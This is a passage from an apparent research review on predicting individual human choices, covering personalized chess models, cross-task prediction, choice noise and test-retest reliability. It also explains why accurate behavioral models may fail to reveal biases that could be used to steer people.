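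The first Maia models fitted to individual players needed thousands of games from each player. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) continued training existing Maia models on one player's games, and its initial experiments used players with at least 10,000 games. According to Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, this extra training improved predictions only for players with about 5,000 games, and made them worse for players with 1,000. Playing 5,000 games takes around 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1% of the players on Lichess, a popular chess site, have played that many.

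Tang and colleagues then built Maia4All, which works with 20 games. They started from Maia-2, a network with one vector for each of 11 rating bands, and trained it further on "prototype" players with long histories, giving each of them a separate vector. For a new player, a second network compares the player's moves with those of the prototypes and blends the vectors of the closest matches. Training on the new player's moves then adjusts this blend without changing the rest of the network.

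The test of Maia4All covered 110 players, using each player's first games of 2023 for fitting and their last 2,048 positions of that year for evaluation. This is harder than predicting choices scattered through a single session. With 20 games, or about 800 positions, accuracy was 53.2%, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2. Going from 20 games to 500 added less than half a percentage point, so the method learned most of what it could about a player from the first 20 games.

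Part of the improvement may not come from modeling the individual player, because the prototypes also changed the shared network. When Tang and colleagues skipped the prototype stage and fitted a player's vector within the original Maia-2, 20 games raised accuracy only from 51.5% to 51.9%. The low final accuracy could mean that the original network responds poorly to individual vectors, or that the prototypes improved its predictions for everybody.

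Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, isolated the player's contribution more cleanly by freezing the rest of the model and comparing a player's own vector of 32 numbers with a generic vector on the same moves. For the strongest players, the model combines Maia-3 with a chess engine's evaluations of candidate moves. The player's own vector reduced prediction error by 0.41% for players rated above 2500 and by 1.10% for club players. Among club players, the reduction grew steadily as ratings fell, from 0.28% in the strongest band to 1.39% in the weakest. Strong players often agree on the right move, while weaker players choose from a wider range of moves that seem reasonable to them.

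Carlson also measured how many moves a new player must make before a vector fitted to them outperforms the generic one. It took about 60 moves, or roughly two games. With fewer moves, the fitted vector did worse, which is the problem partial pooling is meant to prevent.

The gains are just as small for famous players. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) fitted vectors to 16 champions of the 20th century and raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 45.5%. Accuracy rose most for Alekhine, by 1.4 points, and fell slightly for three others. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) modelled eight elite players in two ways and found gains of 0.007 and 0.009 nats per move over a generic model of elite play. By the rule above, the first method would take about 340 moves to give tenfold evidence that a player's own model is better.

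Yet for each of Hanna's eight players, the player's own vector predicted their moves better than any of the other seven did. From about 20 games, the matching network in Maia4All picked the right player out of 1,100 prototypes 89% of the time. A system can recognise someone reliably from their choices and still be hardly any better at predicting the next one, because evidence about identity adds up over a record, while a prediction concerns one move at a time. An average of 0.01 nats of evidence per move comes to 8 nats over 800 moves, which is odds of almost 3,000 to one.

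An average over all moves can also hide where people differ most. Hanna had the models of two players play each other and compared their openings with those in real games between the same players, which were not in the training data. The distance between the two mixes of openings is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With one of the two methods, using individual models reduced this distance from 0.555 to 0.437. Roughly half of the drop may be an artefact of having only 25 to 131 real games per pair. But when Hanna tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight vectors to the players, the correct assignment gave the closest match. A player's choice of opening is a habit that comes up in every game, and an opponent can prepare for it even if most of the player's later moves are no easier to predict than anyone else's.

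### From one task to another

All these methods use a person's record in the same task or game. A model would be more powerful if it could learn about someone in one setting and predict them in another. Asano and colleagues collected data to test this, with 591 people and 261,551 choices in the public version. There were 12 tasks in four categories:

- Bandit tasks, one of them with 30 options.
- Tradeoff tasks, which involve risk or delay.
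- Structure tasks, such as learning to classify shapes.
- Social tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger.

Each person did the three tasks in each of two categories, making about 440 choices in all.

Asano and colleagues' model, Cross-Centaur, is a language model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it on Psych-101, the dataset used to train Centaur, and then on pairs of tasks done by the same person. The model receives a description of one task, everything the person did in it, and a description of a second task. It then predicts the person's choices in the second task one by one, using the earlier choices in that task. They held out about 20% of the participants for testing.

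The last section ended with bandit scores for the person's own record, a stranger's record and no record. These scores are averages over cases where the record came from the same task, a similar one or a very different one, and separating the cases changes the results. The table shows how much using the person's own record instead of a stranger's reduced negative log-likelihood.

| Category of the predicted task | Record from the same task | Record from another task in the category | Record from another category |
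|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Tradeoff | 0.130 | 0.075 | 0.002 |
| Structure | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Social | 0.121 | 0.036 | 0.005 |

Within a category, the person's record helps, most of all for choices about risk and delay. The gains over having no record range from 0.024 to 0.111. They are somewhat larger than the gains over a stranger's record, partly because even a stranger's record usually gives the model a useful example of how people behave.

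The gain from individual data nearly disappears when a model uses a person's choices in one category to predict their choices in another. The gain is about 0.002 nats per choice, so it would take more than a thousand choices to build up ten-to-one evidence in favor of the model that uses the person's data. Compared with having no record, having the person's own record from another category made predictions anywhere from 0.018 nats per choice better to 0.009 worse, and a stranger's record did about as well.

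Asano and colleagues describe Cross-Centaur as successful both within and across categories, and it beat their version of Centaur in both cases. But Cross-Centaur had trained on other people doing these 12 tasks, and Centaur had not. That training explains most of the advantage across categories, since replacing a person's record with a stranger's made so little difference. When they kept a task out of the training data, Cross-Centaur still beat Centaur on nine of the 12 tasks, but its lead was less than 0.01 on seven of them.

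They also tested what information about a person the model's internal state contained, by training a small network to predict from that state whether the person would score above or below the median on some measure in the second task. Chance accuracy was 50%. For tradeoff tasks, where the measure was willingness to take risks, the predictions were 75% correct when the record came from another tradeoff task and 48% when it came from a different category. For bandit and structure tasks, where the measure was how well people performed, predictions based on records from other categories were 61% and 63% correct. Each figure comes from only a few dozen people, so the differences may not hold up. If they do, how carefully someone plays carries over between kinds of task more than their taste for risk does.

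## Noise and change in a person's choices as limits on prediction

The gains from individual data described in the last section were small, either because today's models may be missing much of what sets one person apart from another or because there may be little left to find. Even a perfect model would make mistakes, because people who face the same options twice don't always choose the same one, which is called stochastic choice. People also change from week to week, so a model that fits someone today may fit them less well next month.

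### Working out the noise ceiling

Suppose we ask a person two-option questions, ask each one again later, and find that the two answers match 75% of the time. Let p be the probability that the person picks the option they favour. The answers match if both go to the favoured option or both go to the other one, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.75

which gives p = (1 + √0.5) / 2, or about 0.85. A perfect model would name the favoured option every time and be right on about 85% of answers. This noise ceiling is higher than the match rate because a prediction has to cope with the noise in one answer, while a match depends on the noise in two. The perfect model's negative log-likelihood would be 0.42, not zero.

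The calculation assumes that p is the same for every question. If the person instead always gives the same answer to half of the questions and chooses at random between the two answers on the rest, the match rates are 100% and 50%. These still average 75%, but the best possible accuracy is now also 75%. For any other mix of easy and hard questions with the same average match rate, the best possible accuracy is between 75% and 85%, so the formula gives the highest possible figure.

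Memory causes a different problem. Suppose a person answers at random the first time, and half the time remembers that answer and repeats it. The match rate is again 75%, but no model can predict the first answer better than chance, and a model given the first answer can predict the second only 75% of the time. If someone deliberately switches every time, the match rate is zero, but a model given the first answer can predict the second perfectly. The ceiling therefore depends on the information given to the model, and a model given a person's earlier answers can beat a ceiling that ignores them.

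Centaur did exactly this. In *Centaur* (2024), an earlier version of their paper, Binz and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling for two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between money sooner and money later. Most of their other experiments don't allow a simple estimate, because each choice depends on what happened before it. With the whole session so far in view, Centaur went well past the estimated ceiling in both cases. When it had to predict each answer in isolation, it only matched the specialised cognitive models and reached about half of the ceiling. (This must mean half of the possible improvement, or something similar, since half of the best possible accuracy would be worse than guessing.)

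The specialised models scored 0.66 in these two experiments, hardly better than the 0.69 for guessing, while Centaur scored 0.43 when given the person's earlier answers. Nearly all of Centaur's advantage in these experiments therefore came from those answers. A model given only the question still has room to improve, but nobody has a good estimate of how much a model that is also given the earlier answers could improve.

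### Random choices and missed patterns

When a formula predicts someone's choices badly, the person may be choosing partly at random, or the formula may be missing a pattern. One way to find out is to repeat the situation exactly. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people played identical slot-machine games more than once. Some of the variation in their choices recurred when they replayed a game, so it can't have been random, but a substantial part did not recur. That part may not all be random either, because people played other games in between and may have changed their strategy.

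Luo and colleagues looked for the missing pattern with neural networks instead. They measured fit with a pseudo-R², which compares a model's negative log-likelihood with that of a baseline that knows only how often people choose each side:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (model's score / baseline's score)

A value of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and 1 means perfect prediction. The simple model of this game, the Horizon task, reached 0.217. Seven networks reached between 0.312 and 0.385, so some of the behaviour that the simple model left as noise was predictable. The networks' gain in accuracy was much smaller, between one and three percentage points. They mostly gave better estimates of how likely each choice was, and less often changed the prediction of which machine the person would pick.

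The paper's main test compares short games, which have one free choice, with long games, which have six. Exploring is more worthwhile in a long game because there is time to use what one learns, and people's first free choice is less predictable there. If the extra variation followed a hidden pattern, flexible networks should have detected it, and the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of game should have closed. The gap was 7.5 percentage points with the simple model and 8.0 with the networks, or 6.0 when the networks were also given the player's identity. It was still 5.4 points when the networks carried over information from earlier games. The networks also showed a gap of 7.5 points in the first game each person played, so practice can't be the whole explanation.

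The title *Random Exploration is Random* is stronger than the paper's conclusion. Luo and colleagues accept that the remaining gap doesn't prove true randomness. Where players were looking, how much they fidgeted or how bored they were could have influenced their choices systematically, and the data include none of this. The comparison also covers only the extra variation in long games, so it doesn't measure how much of the variation in short games is random.

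Although the networks had quite different designs, six of the seven had negative log-likelihoods between 0.426 and 0.460. This suggests that there isn't much more to learn from their inputs, which were the four instructed rounds, the type of game and the player's identity. Adding data from a camera or a heart-rate monitor might improve prediction more than using a larger network would.

Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024), in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, apply similar reasoning to one person at a time. If a recurrent neural network (RNN) predicts a person's choices much better than a formula does, the formula is probably wrong for that person. If the RNN does no better, the person's choices are probably noisy. They first tested this on 300 simulated choosers with known rules in a two-stage task. In 86% of cases, comparing the two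 predictions gave the correct answer about whether a formula was the right one.

They found that the best moment to stop training a network also indicates how noisy a person's choices are. A network first learns real patterns and later starts to memorise chance variations, which makes its predictions of new choices worse. This happens sooner when the choices are noisier. Among the simulated choosers, the correlation between the amount of noise and the best moment to stop was between −0.62 and −0.74.

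The team then used both methods on 54 people. The standard formula for the task predicted people with lower IQ scores somewhat less well (a correlation of 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.55). The RNN predicted better than the formula overall, by about the same margin at every IQ level, and it reached its best performance earlier in training for people with lower scores. Ger and colleagues tentatively conclude that people with lower scores chose more noisily rather than following a different rule.

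The evidence is thin because it comes from so few people. The test sessions also took place roughly 6 and 18 months after the session used for training, so anyone who had changed strategy would have looked noisy. And the RNN's score is only a lower bound on the ceiling, since in the simulations the RNN always came second to the true formula.

Unpredictability can also be useful to the person. *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* mentions two cases, strategic situations and exploration, and cites studies in which subjects learned how unpredictable to be. A rock-paper-scissors player who notices that an opponent is predicting their moves has a reason to play more randomly, which lowers the best accuracy any predictor could achieve.

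### How much people change

A long record averages out random choices, but it doesn't help if the person has changed. This can happen within a session, as people learn the task or lose interest, and a formula with fixed parameters will treat the resulting errors as noise. Ger, Nachmani and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters*, trained a network on simulated learners to estimate learning parameters that change from trial to trial. Such a model can follow a person whose learning rate drops halfway through a session, but it can't predict the drop beforehand.

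Researchers usually measure change between sessions with test-retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's scores on the same test on two occasions. It is 1 if everyone keeps their place relative to the others, and 0 if scores from the first session don't help predict who will score high in the second. Reliability is low when each person's scores vary a lot between sessions, but also when people differ little from one another, because even a little noise then changes their order.

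Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues (2017), in *A large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*, gave 150 people the same 37 tasks and 23 questionnaires twice, on average 115 days apart. *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* reports that the questionnaires had an average reliability of 0.80 and the tasks only 0.45. Tasks varied a lot (the standard deviation was 0.21), and measures of how people weigh delayed rewards were much more reliable than most. The questionnaire figure describes the average of both sessions, which is more reliable than either session alone. The task figure probably does too, in which case a single session of a typical task would have a reliability of about 0.29.

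Risk-taking shows the same contrast. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) collected 39 measures from 1,507 adults and retested 109 of the adults after six months. Questions about willingness to take risks had an average retest reliability of 0.68 (interval 0.64 to 0.72). Behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries, averaged 0.46, with a wider interval of 0.29 to 0.63. A general factor that combined what the measures had in common reached 0.85. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* later found the same pattern in a much larger collection of data. Across 358 measures of risk preference, behavioural ones were considerably less stable than questionnaires about risk, personality or mood.

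Asking people about themselves can give a stable measure, but it won't help predict their choices if it measures something else. In the data of Frey and colleagues, the average correlation between what people said about their appetite for risk and what they did in the tasks was 0.06.

Parameters of fitted choice models are not clearly more stable than ordinary task scores. *Long-term stability of computational parameters during approach-avoidance conflict* followed 324 people, many of them psychiatric patients, for a year, using a task in which people weigh rewards against unpleasant outcomes. The model's two parameters had reliabilities of 0.46 and 0.52. Reliability can be higher over shorter periods. Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, tested how 72 healthy volunteers weighed effort, punishment and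 reward, and retested them four weeks later. Most parameters correlated above 0.5 across the two visits.

These figures do not measure accuracy. In the year-long study, the fitted model still picked the right action out of nine 81% of the time at the second visit. A model can describe everyone well at both visits even if the differences between people have partly changed between visits. The main risk of low reliability is that individual data will improve predictions less.

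### Why the scores move

*Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* (Schurr, Reznik and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed record of such changes. Ninety people did seven short tasks every week for 12 weeks and reported on their mood and daily activities. The team fitted 19 parameters to each person's choices each week. The parameters' reliability ranged from just under 0.5 to 0.99. Half had poor to moderate stability, and the rest had moderate to excellent stability.

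The researchers tested whether their method had caused the lower reliability figures by running it on simulated people whose parameters never changed. Reliability was then nearly perfect for every parameter. They therefore attribute the lower figures to changes in the real people, not simply to short tasks or similarity among participants.

Part of the change was predictable. In one task, people had to learn when to press a key and when to hold back. People tend to press when there is something to win and hold back when there is something to lose, even when this is the wrong response. This tendency weakened with practice. People also responded more strongly to rewards and punishments over the weeks, and practice accounted for about half of the variation in this parameter over time. The same parameter had a reliability of 0.99, so people's ranking hardly changed even though everyone's sensitivity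 did. A model fitted in the first week would still have ranked people correctly in the twelfth, but its estimate of each person's sensitivity would have been wrong.

Practice can change how people behave in a task without making them better at it. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, people took advice more often in their second session and were more likely to stick with a strategy after it had worked, but their accuracy stayed about the same. A stored model of how readily they took advice in the first session would have been out of date by the second.

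### What low reliability does to a prediction

Noise in two measures limits how strongly they can correlate:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Two tasks that measure the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.46, will correlate at only 0.46. In the risk study, behavioural tasks correlated at 0.08 on average. Dividing by 0.46 to correct for noise raises this to about 0.17, so noise explains some of the disagreement, but the tasks would hardly agree even without it. Frey and colleagues made this correction for each pair of measures, and the gap between tasks and questionnaires remained. Noisy measures and real differences between tasks may also explain why a person's record in one kind of task did so little to improve Cross-Centaur's predictions in another.

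People's tendency to repeat their last choice shows what this means for a model of one person. Suppose measured repeat rates average 60% across people, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a reliability of 0.46. If someone repeats 80% of the time in the first session, the best forecast for the second session is 60 + 0.46 × 20, or about 69%, which is less than half as far above the average as the first measurement.

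The gain from individual data shrinks even faster, roughly with the square of the reliability. If repeat rates were perfectly stable, knowing each person's rate would improve prediction by an average of about 0.1² / (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.021 nats per choice. With a reliability of 0.46, the improvement would be 0.0044 nats. By the rule from the last section, tenfold evidence for the individual model would then require more than 500 choices instead of about 110.

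### Can better measurement fix this?

Many researchers attribute low reliability to the measurement rather than to the people. Experimenters designed many of these tasks to produce an effect in nearly everyone, but telling people apart requires tasks on which they differ. If most people master a task by the second session, few differences remain to measure, and a harder version may distinguish people better.

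Reliability also depends on how the model is fitted. Schurr and colleagues used a hierarchical model with partial pooling, which pulls each person's weekly estimates towards that person's average, and each person's average towards the group's. When they treated all the sessions as unrelated, reliability fell for every parameter, in most cases into the range that psychologists call poor. Their high figures therefore fairly describe what 12 weeks of data can reveal about a person. They are less informative about how well one week's choices predict the next, because the model had already pulled the weekly estimates closer together.

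More trials also help, but only against some of the noise. Suppose 45% of the variation in scores from one session comes from lasting differences between people, 25% from day-to-day changes within each person, and 30% from noise in individual choices. Reliability, the share that comes from lasting differences, is then 0.45. Making the session four times as long cuts the choice noise to a quarter of its size and raises reliability to 45 / (45 + 25 + 7.5) = 0.58. Even a much longer session can't raise it above 45 / 70 = 0.64. If we spread the trials from the fourfold session evenly over four days instead, the day-to-day variation also falls to a quarter, and reliability reaches 0.77.

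This favours anyone who sees a person briefly but often, as a shop or an app may, over a laboratory that sees them for one long afternoon. It doesn't correct for slow change, though. Someone's average over the past year may measure very reliably what they were like during that year but be a worse guide to what they will do after moving house or losing a job.

The criticism of older tasks is sound, and better-designed studies find higher reliability. But the simulations by Schurr and colleagues are good evidence that some of the instability comes from changes in the people themselves, which better measurement would capture more precisely but not remove. Giving recent choices more weight can help a model account for these changes, but it leaves the model with less data to learn from.

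### One choice and many

Noise firmly limits the prediction of a single choice without putting the same limit on shifting an average. Suppose an offer raises the chance that a person buys something from 2% to 3%. The best prediction for any one person is still that they won't buy, with or without the offer, and it will be right at least 97% of the time. The seller can't tell who will buy because of the offer, but can expect about 10,000 extra sales from making it to a million people. Chance alone would typically change the total by fewer than 200.

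The same holds for one person who chooses many times. If a steering policy raises a person's rate of choosing the target from 50% to 60%, an observer who always predicts the target will still be wrong 40% of the time. Yet over 100 choices, the policy produces about ten extra target choices, which is twice the typical variation due to chance. The policy works as long as the person responds to it in the same direction on average.

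## Why accurate prediction may not reveal an exploitable bias

The seller in the last example knew how much the offer changed people's chance of buying. Even a very accurate choice model may lack that information, because steering people's choices creates situations that the model's tests did not cover.

### Letting a model run free

Researchers usually train steering policies on simulated people, because a policy may need a huge number of attempts before it works. Simulating a person is harder for a choice model than the prediction tests described so far. In those tests, the model predicts a real person's next choice from their earlier ones, and if it gets one wrong, its next prediction still uses what the person actually chose. In free-running simulation, the model picks an option at random according to its own probabilities, receives the reward for that option, and adds both to the history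 it uses for its next choice, so errors can build up.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a very simple model. In the task, one button gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swap after 50 of the 100 trials. The model predicts each choice using only the person's last choice and how often they repeat choices. If they repeat 90% of the time, the model's negative log-likelihood is 0.33, less than half the 0.69 for guessing. But when the model generates its own sequence of choices, it presses one button about ten times in a row and then switches to the other, regardless of which is rewarded more often. A steering policy trained on this simulated person would learn that rewards have no effect on choices.

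Centaur, the large language model trained on human choices, has had mixed results when it plays through a task on its own instead of predicting a person's next choice. Binz and colleagues had it play the Horizon task, the game with two slot machines. Its average reward was 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and it explored uncertain machines about as much as people did. In a two-stage task, some people plan ahead and others repeat choices that were rewarded. Centaur's simulated players included both types and mixtures of the two.

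Namazova and colleagues also ran Centaur on the Horizon task. People explore more at the start of long games than short ones, then increasingly choose the better machine as a long game goes on. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did, but its own choices showed neither this difference between short and long games nor a similar improvement during long ones.

In the task where the buttons swap, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama, the language model it was built from, but adapted less to the swap when generating its own sequence of choices. In some runs it kept pressing the same button to the end. The comparison data came from a Q-learning formula, not people, so this test shows that a model can be better at prediction and worse at simulation, but it doesn't measure how far Centaur is from human behaviour. In a third task, which was not in Centaur's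 training data, people had to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards. Centaur did worse than a specialised model at both prediction and simulation, and made far more errors than people.

The two Horizon results may both be right because the teams measured different things. A simulated player can earn a realistic total while exploring at the wrong times. A steering policy acts on one choice at a time, so timing matters, and the test by Namazova and colleagues is more relevant here.

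Binz and Schulz tested CORE, the small model built around memory, much more broadly. They used it to simulate the participants in 47 experiments and checked whether the simulated data showed the effects reported in the original studies. CORE reproduced 50 of 67 effects. It did best on exploration (11 of 11) and learning from rewards (10 of 11), and less well on choices about risk and delay (9 of 13) and on language and social judgement (7 of 12).

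Two of the misses are textbook biases. One is a framing effect, in which people judge a moral dilemma differently depending on its wording. The other is the decoy effect, in which an inferior third option makes a similar but better one more attractive. For example, a shop can make an expensive camera look better by placing a worse one beside it at the same price. A policy trained on CORE would be unlikely to discover either tactic, even though both work on people.

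Binz and Schulz suggest that many of the misses reflect CORE's lack of knowledge from outside the laboratory. Six of them were in the right direction but not statistically significant, and some of those effects are fragile in the human data too. But the test was lenient about effect size, since an effect counted as reproduced if it was significant and in the right direction. Someone choosing between two tactics for steering a person needs to know which has the larger effect.

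Models that predict almost equally well can also differ more widely in simulation. When Binz and Schulz removed CORE's ability to forget, its prediction score worsened only from 0.44 to 0.46, but the number of effects it reproduced fell from 50 to 42. It no longer reproduced, for example, how people's willingness to take risks depends on context.

### Predicting a choice and predicting a response

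A model can predict choices well and still be wrong about what would happen if the rewards changed. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations* tests this with simulated choosers, whose true decision rule is known. In one version of the task, they learn the values of four options from drifting rewards and pick the one with the highest learned value, except in 10% of choices, which are random.

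A version of Llama trained on these choices scored 0.392, compared with 1.386 for guessing. When trained without seeing any rewards, it still scored 0.475, because past choices carry information about past rewards. Someone who has chosen the third option for ten rounds in a row has probably been getting high rewards from it, so a model can predict the eleventh choice without seeing those rewards.

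The study then replaced each chooser's rewards with those of another chooser, leaving the recorded choices and the trained models unchanged. Many of the recorded choices no longer fit the true rule, and the rule's score rose from 0.356 to 2.423. Llama's score rose only from 0.392 to 0.586. It had learned to rely heavily on past choices, so changing the rewards changed its predictions far too little.

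The table compares the models on both tests, and lower numbers are better in each column. The second column measures how far the change in a model's probabilities was from the change under the true rule.

| Model | Prediction score | Error in the response to new rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a softmax | 0.556 | 0.407 |
| Recurrent network | 0.412 | 0.501 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.592 |
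| Llama | 0.392 | 0.539 |

The simple formula was the worst predictor, but its response to the new rewards was the closest to the truth. However, in a second task, where neighbouring squares on a grid had similar rewards, Llama beat the formula on both measures.

The swap also produces strange histories, in which a chooser may keep returning to an option that now appears to give poor rewards. When a policy steers a real person, the person's choices respond to the rewards, so the error could be smaller. But the study still shows that a model can score well without having learned how rewards affect choices.

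The same problem arises when somebody has to decide which real people to influence. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed an experiment with more than 53,000 college students in New York, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive reminders to renew their financial aid. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who renewed by the deadline from 37% to 43%.

With a budget that covered reminders for only half of the students, the best targets were those with a middling chance of renewing. Targeting those least likely to renew did very poorly, worse even than targeting those most likely to renew. If a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of renewing by the same amount, it has the least effect on the students whose behaviour is easiest to predict. When the odds are multiplied by 1.3, for example, a 50% chance of renewing rises to 56.5%, while a 5% chance rises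 only to 6.4% and a 95% chance to 96.1%.

Prediction was still useful, because direct estimates of each student's response were noisy and the researchers did better by combining a prediction of who would renew with a simple formula for the effect of a reminder. They estimate that their preferred policy would achieve about 75% of the full benefit by reminding half of the students. They could only find this out because the experiment had assigned reminders at random, since records of who renewed in earlier years would not have been enough.

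### Situations nobody has been in

Extrapolation error is the error a model makes in situations unlike those in its training data. It is a particular problem for a system that uses the model to steer a person's decisions, because the system chooses the situations, and a search for the strongest tactic tends to find tactics whose effect the model overestimates.

Suppose a system can choose among 100 new offers, each of which half of all people would accept, but the model's estimates of the acceptance rates are typically off by 5 percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 63%, but if the system picks that offer, only 50% of people will accept it. If the offers are more unusual and the estimates are typically off by 15 points, the highest estimate will be about 88%, and the actual acceptance rate will still be 50%.

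Tests on recorded human choices can't detect this problem. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT* that such tests don't show how a model behaves in states that few or no people reached. To judge whether AI agents behave like people in 25 psychological tasks, including in such states, the researchers trained a recurrent network on human choices for each task and used it as the standard. Given human histories, the networks closely reproduced the main patterns in human behavior. Using them as the standard in states without human data assumes that they are also right there, and a steering policy trained on a simulated person relies on the same assumption.

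A steerer can reduce the error by staying close to familiar situations, but this rules out some tactics that might have worked. It can also try tactics on real people and retrain the model on their responses. A company with millions of users can do this far more easily than a laboratory.

### The same choice for different reasons

Even a model that predicts every response correctly may not reveal a bias. Suppose Ana and Ben both take $50 now over $60 in a week. Ana discounts steadily, multiplying the value of money by 0.8 for each week of delay. To her, the $60 is worth $60 × 0.8 = $48, less than the $50. Ben has a present bias. He multiplies the value of any delayed money by 0.7, and then by 0.98 for each week of delay. To him, the $60 is worth $60 × 0.7 × 0.98 = $41.16, so he takes the $50 too.

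Now move both dates ten weeks away:

| | $50 in ten weeks | $60 in eleven weeks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 × 0.8¹⁰ = $5.37 | 60 × 0.8¹¹ = $5.15 | $50 |
| Ben | 50 × 0.7 × 0.98¹⁰ = $28.60 | 60 × 0.7 × 0.98¹¹ = $33.63 | $60 |

Only Ben is willing to wait. If we ask him again when the ten weeks are up, he will change his mind and take the $50. A model trained only on choices between money now and money next week could predict both people perfectly without distinguishing them.

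The second question doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose Carla discounts by 0.98 a week and has no present bias, but believes that any promised payment has a 30% chance of never arriving. She therefore multiplies the value of everything that isn't immediate by 0.7, as Ben does, and makes the same choices. Ben's choices go against his own earlier plans, while Carla's are sensible if her belief is right. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, economists showed in the 1990s that determining a person's rewards, discounting and beliefs from their choices requires further assumptions.

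### Why more data of the same kind cannot help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They divide a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and errors:

behaviour = planner(reward function)

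An observer sees only the left side of this equation. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour. Someone who loses every game of chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't show which explanation is right.

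A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Three of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always gets it wrong.

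Some unrealistic explanations of a person's behaviour take little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer, but they don't prove it. Favouring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a realistic explanation from its mirror image, because reversing both the goals and the planner adds almost nothing to the explanation's length.

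People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as a reasonable choice, which they say nobody can derive from behaviour alone. The result means that any method for inferring a person's goals relies on such assumptions, but it doesn't make those goals unknowable.

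### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Systematic errors are hard to capture with the usual assumption that people choose better options more often and make random errors, as in the softmax. Random error can't explain why people so often err in the same direction. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as misleading. If we attribute the student's behaviour to a preference for immediate rewards, we might wrongly conclude that they enjoy writing through the night.

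Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases of simulated choosers from data. The choosers moved around a grid in search of rewards, and some were short-sighted, overconfident or tempted by nearby rewards. A neural network learned how the choosers turned goals into moves and then used this to infer their goals. The researchers then had a perfect planner pursue the inferred goals and measured the reward it collected as a share of the maximum possible.

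The result was 90% when the network could first learn from tasks with known goals, and about 86% when it instead started from the assumption that choosers are close to rational. Treating the choosers as perfectly rational gave 67%, and assuming random errors gave 80%. With neither known goals nor the assumption of near-rationality, the result was below 3%, as we would expect from the impossibility proof.

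The network was itself an imperfect planner, and in some cases its planning errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. An exact planner that assumed rationality did better than the learned one for all five types of chooser that had a bias but made no random errors. The exact planner failed badly on some of the choosers that also made random errors, falling to 9%. All of these choosers were simulated, and each kept the same bias in every task, which people may not do.

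Later work also depends on its assumptions. *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers biases caused by imperfect memory, but only when the general form of the memory model and the workings of the task are known in advance. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning how to get what they want. It proves that some methods can recover a person's goals under particular assumptions about how that person improves, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

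Knowing the exact form of a bias may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership with a value of −1, a workout with a value of −16, and a later benefit with a value of 30. The person divides the value of anything one step away by 2 and anything two steps away by 3. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. After joining, the workout is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home.

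Someone who doesn't foresee this will join and never exercise, while someone who does foresee it won't join and will look just like a person who doesn't care about the benefits of exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity is very common. An observer generally can't work out what would be best for a person if they weighed the future consistently, even with unlimited data from one setting and full knowledge of how the person discounts. Observing the same person in several settings can rule out some explanations, as moving the dates did for Ana and Ben.

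### Testing for a bias by intervening

An observer who can change the situation may learn more than one who only watches. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) analyses a user who chooses among slot machines. Suppose a machine pays off 40% of the time, but the user mistakes a quarter of the losses for wins. The user then perceives a win 55% of the time (0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6) and behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose machine pays off 55% of the time, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two apart.

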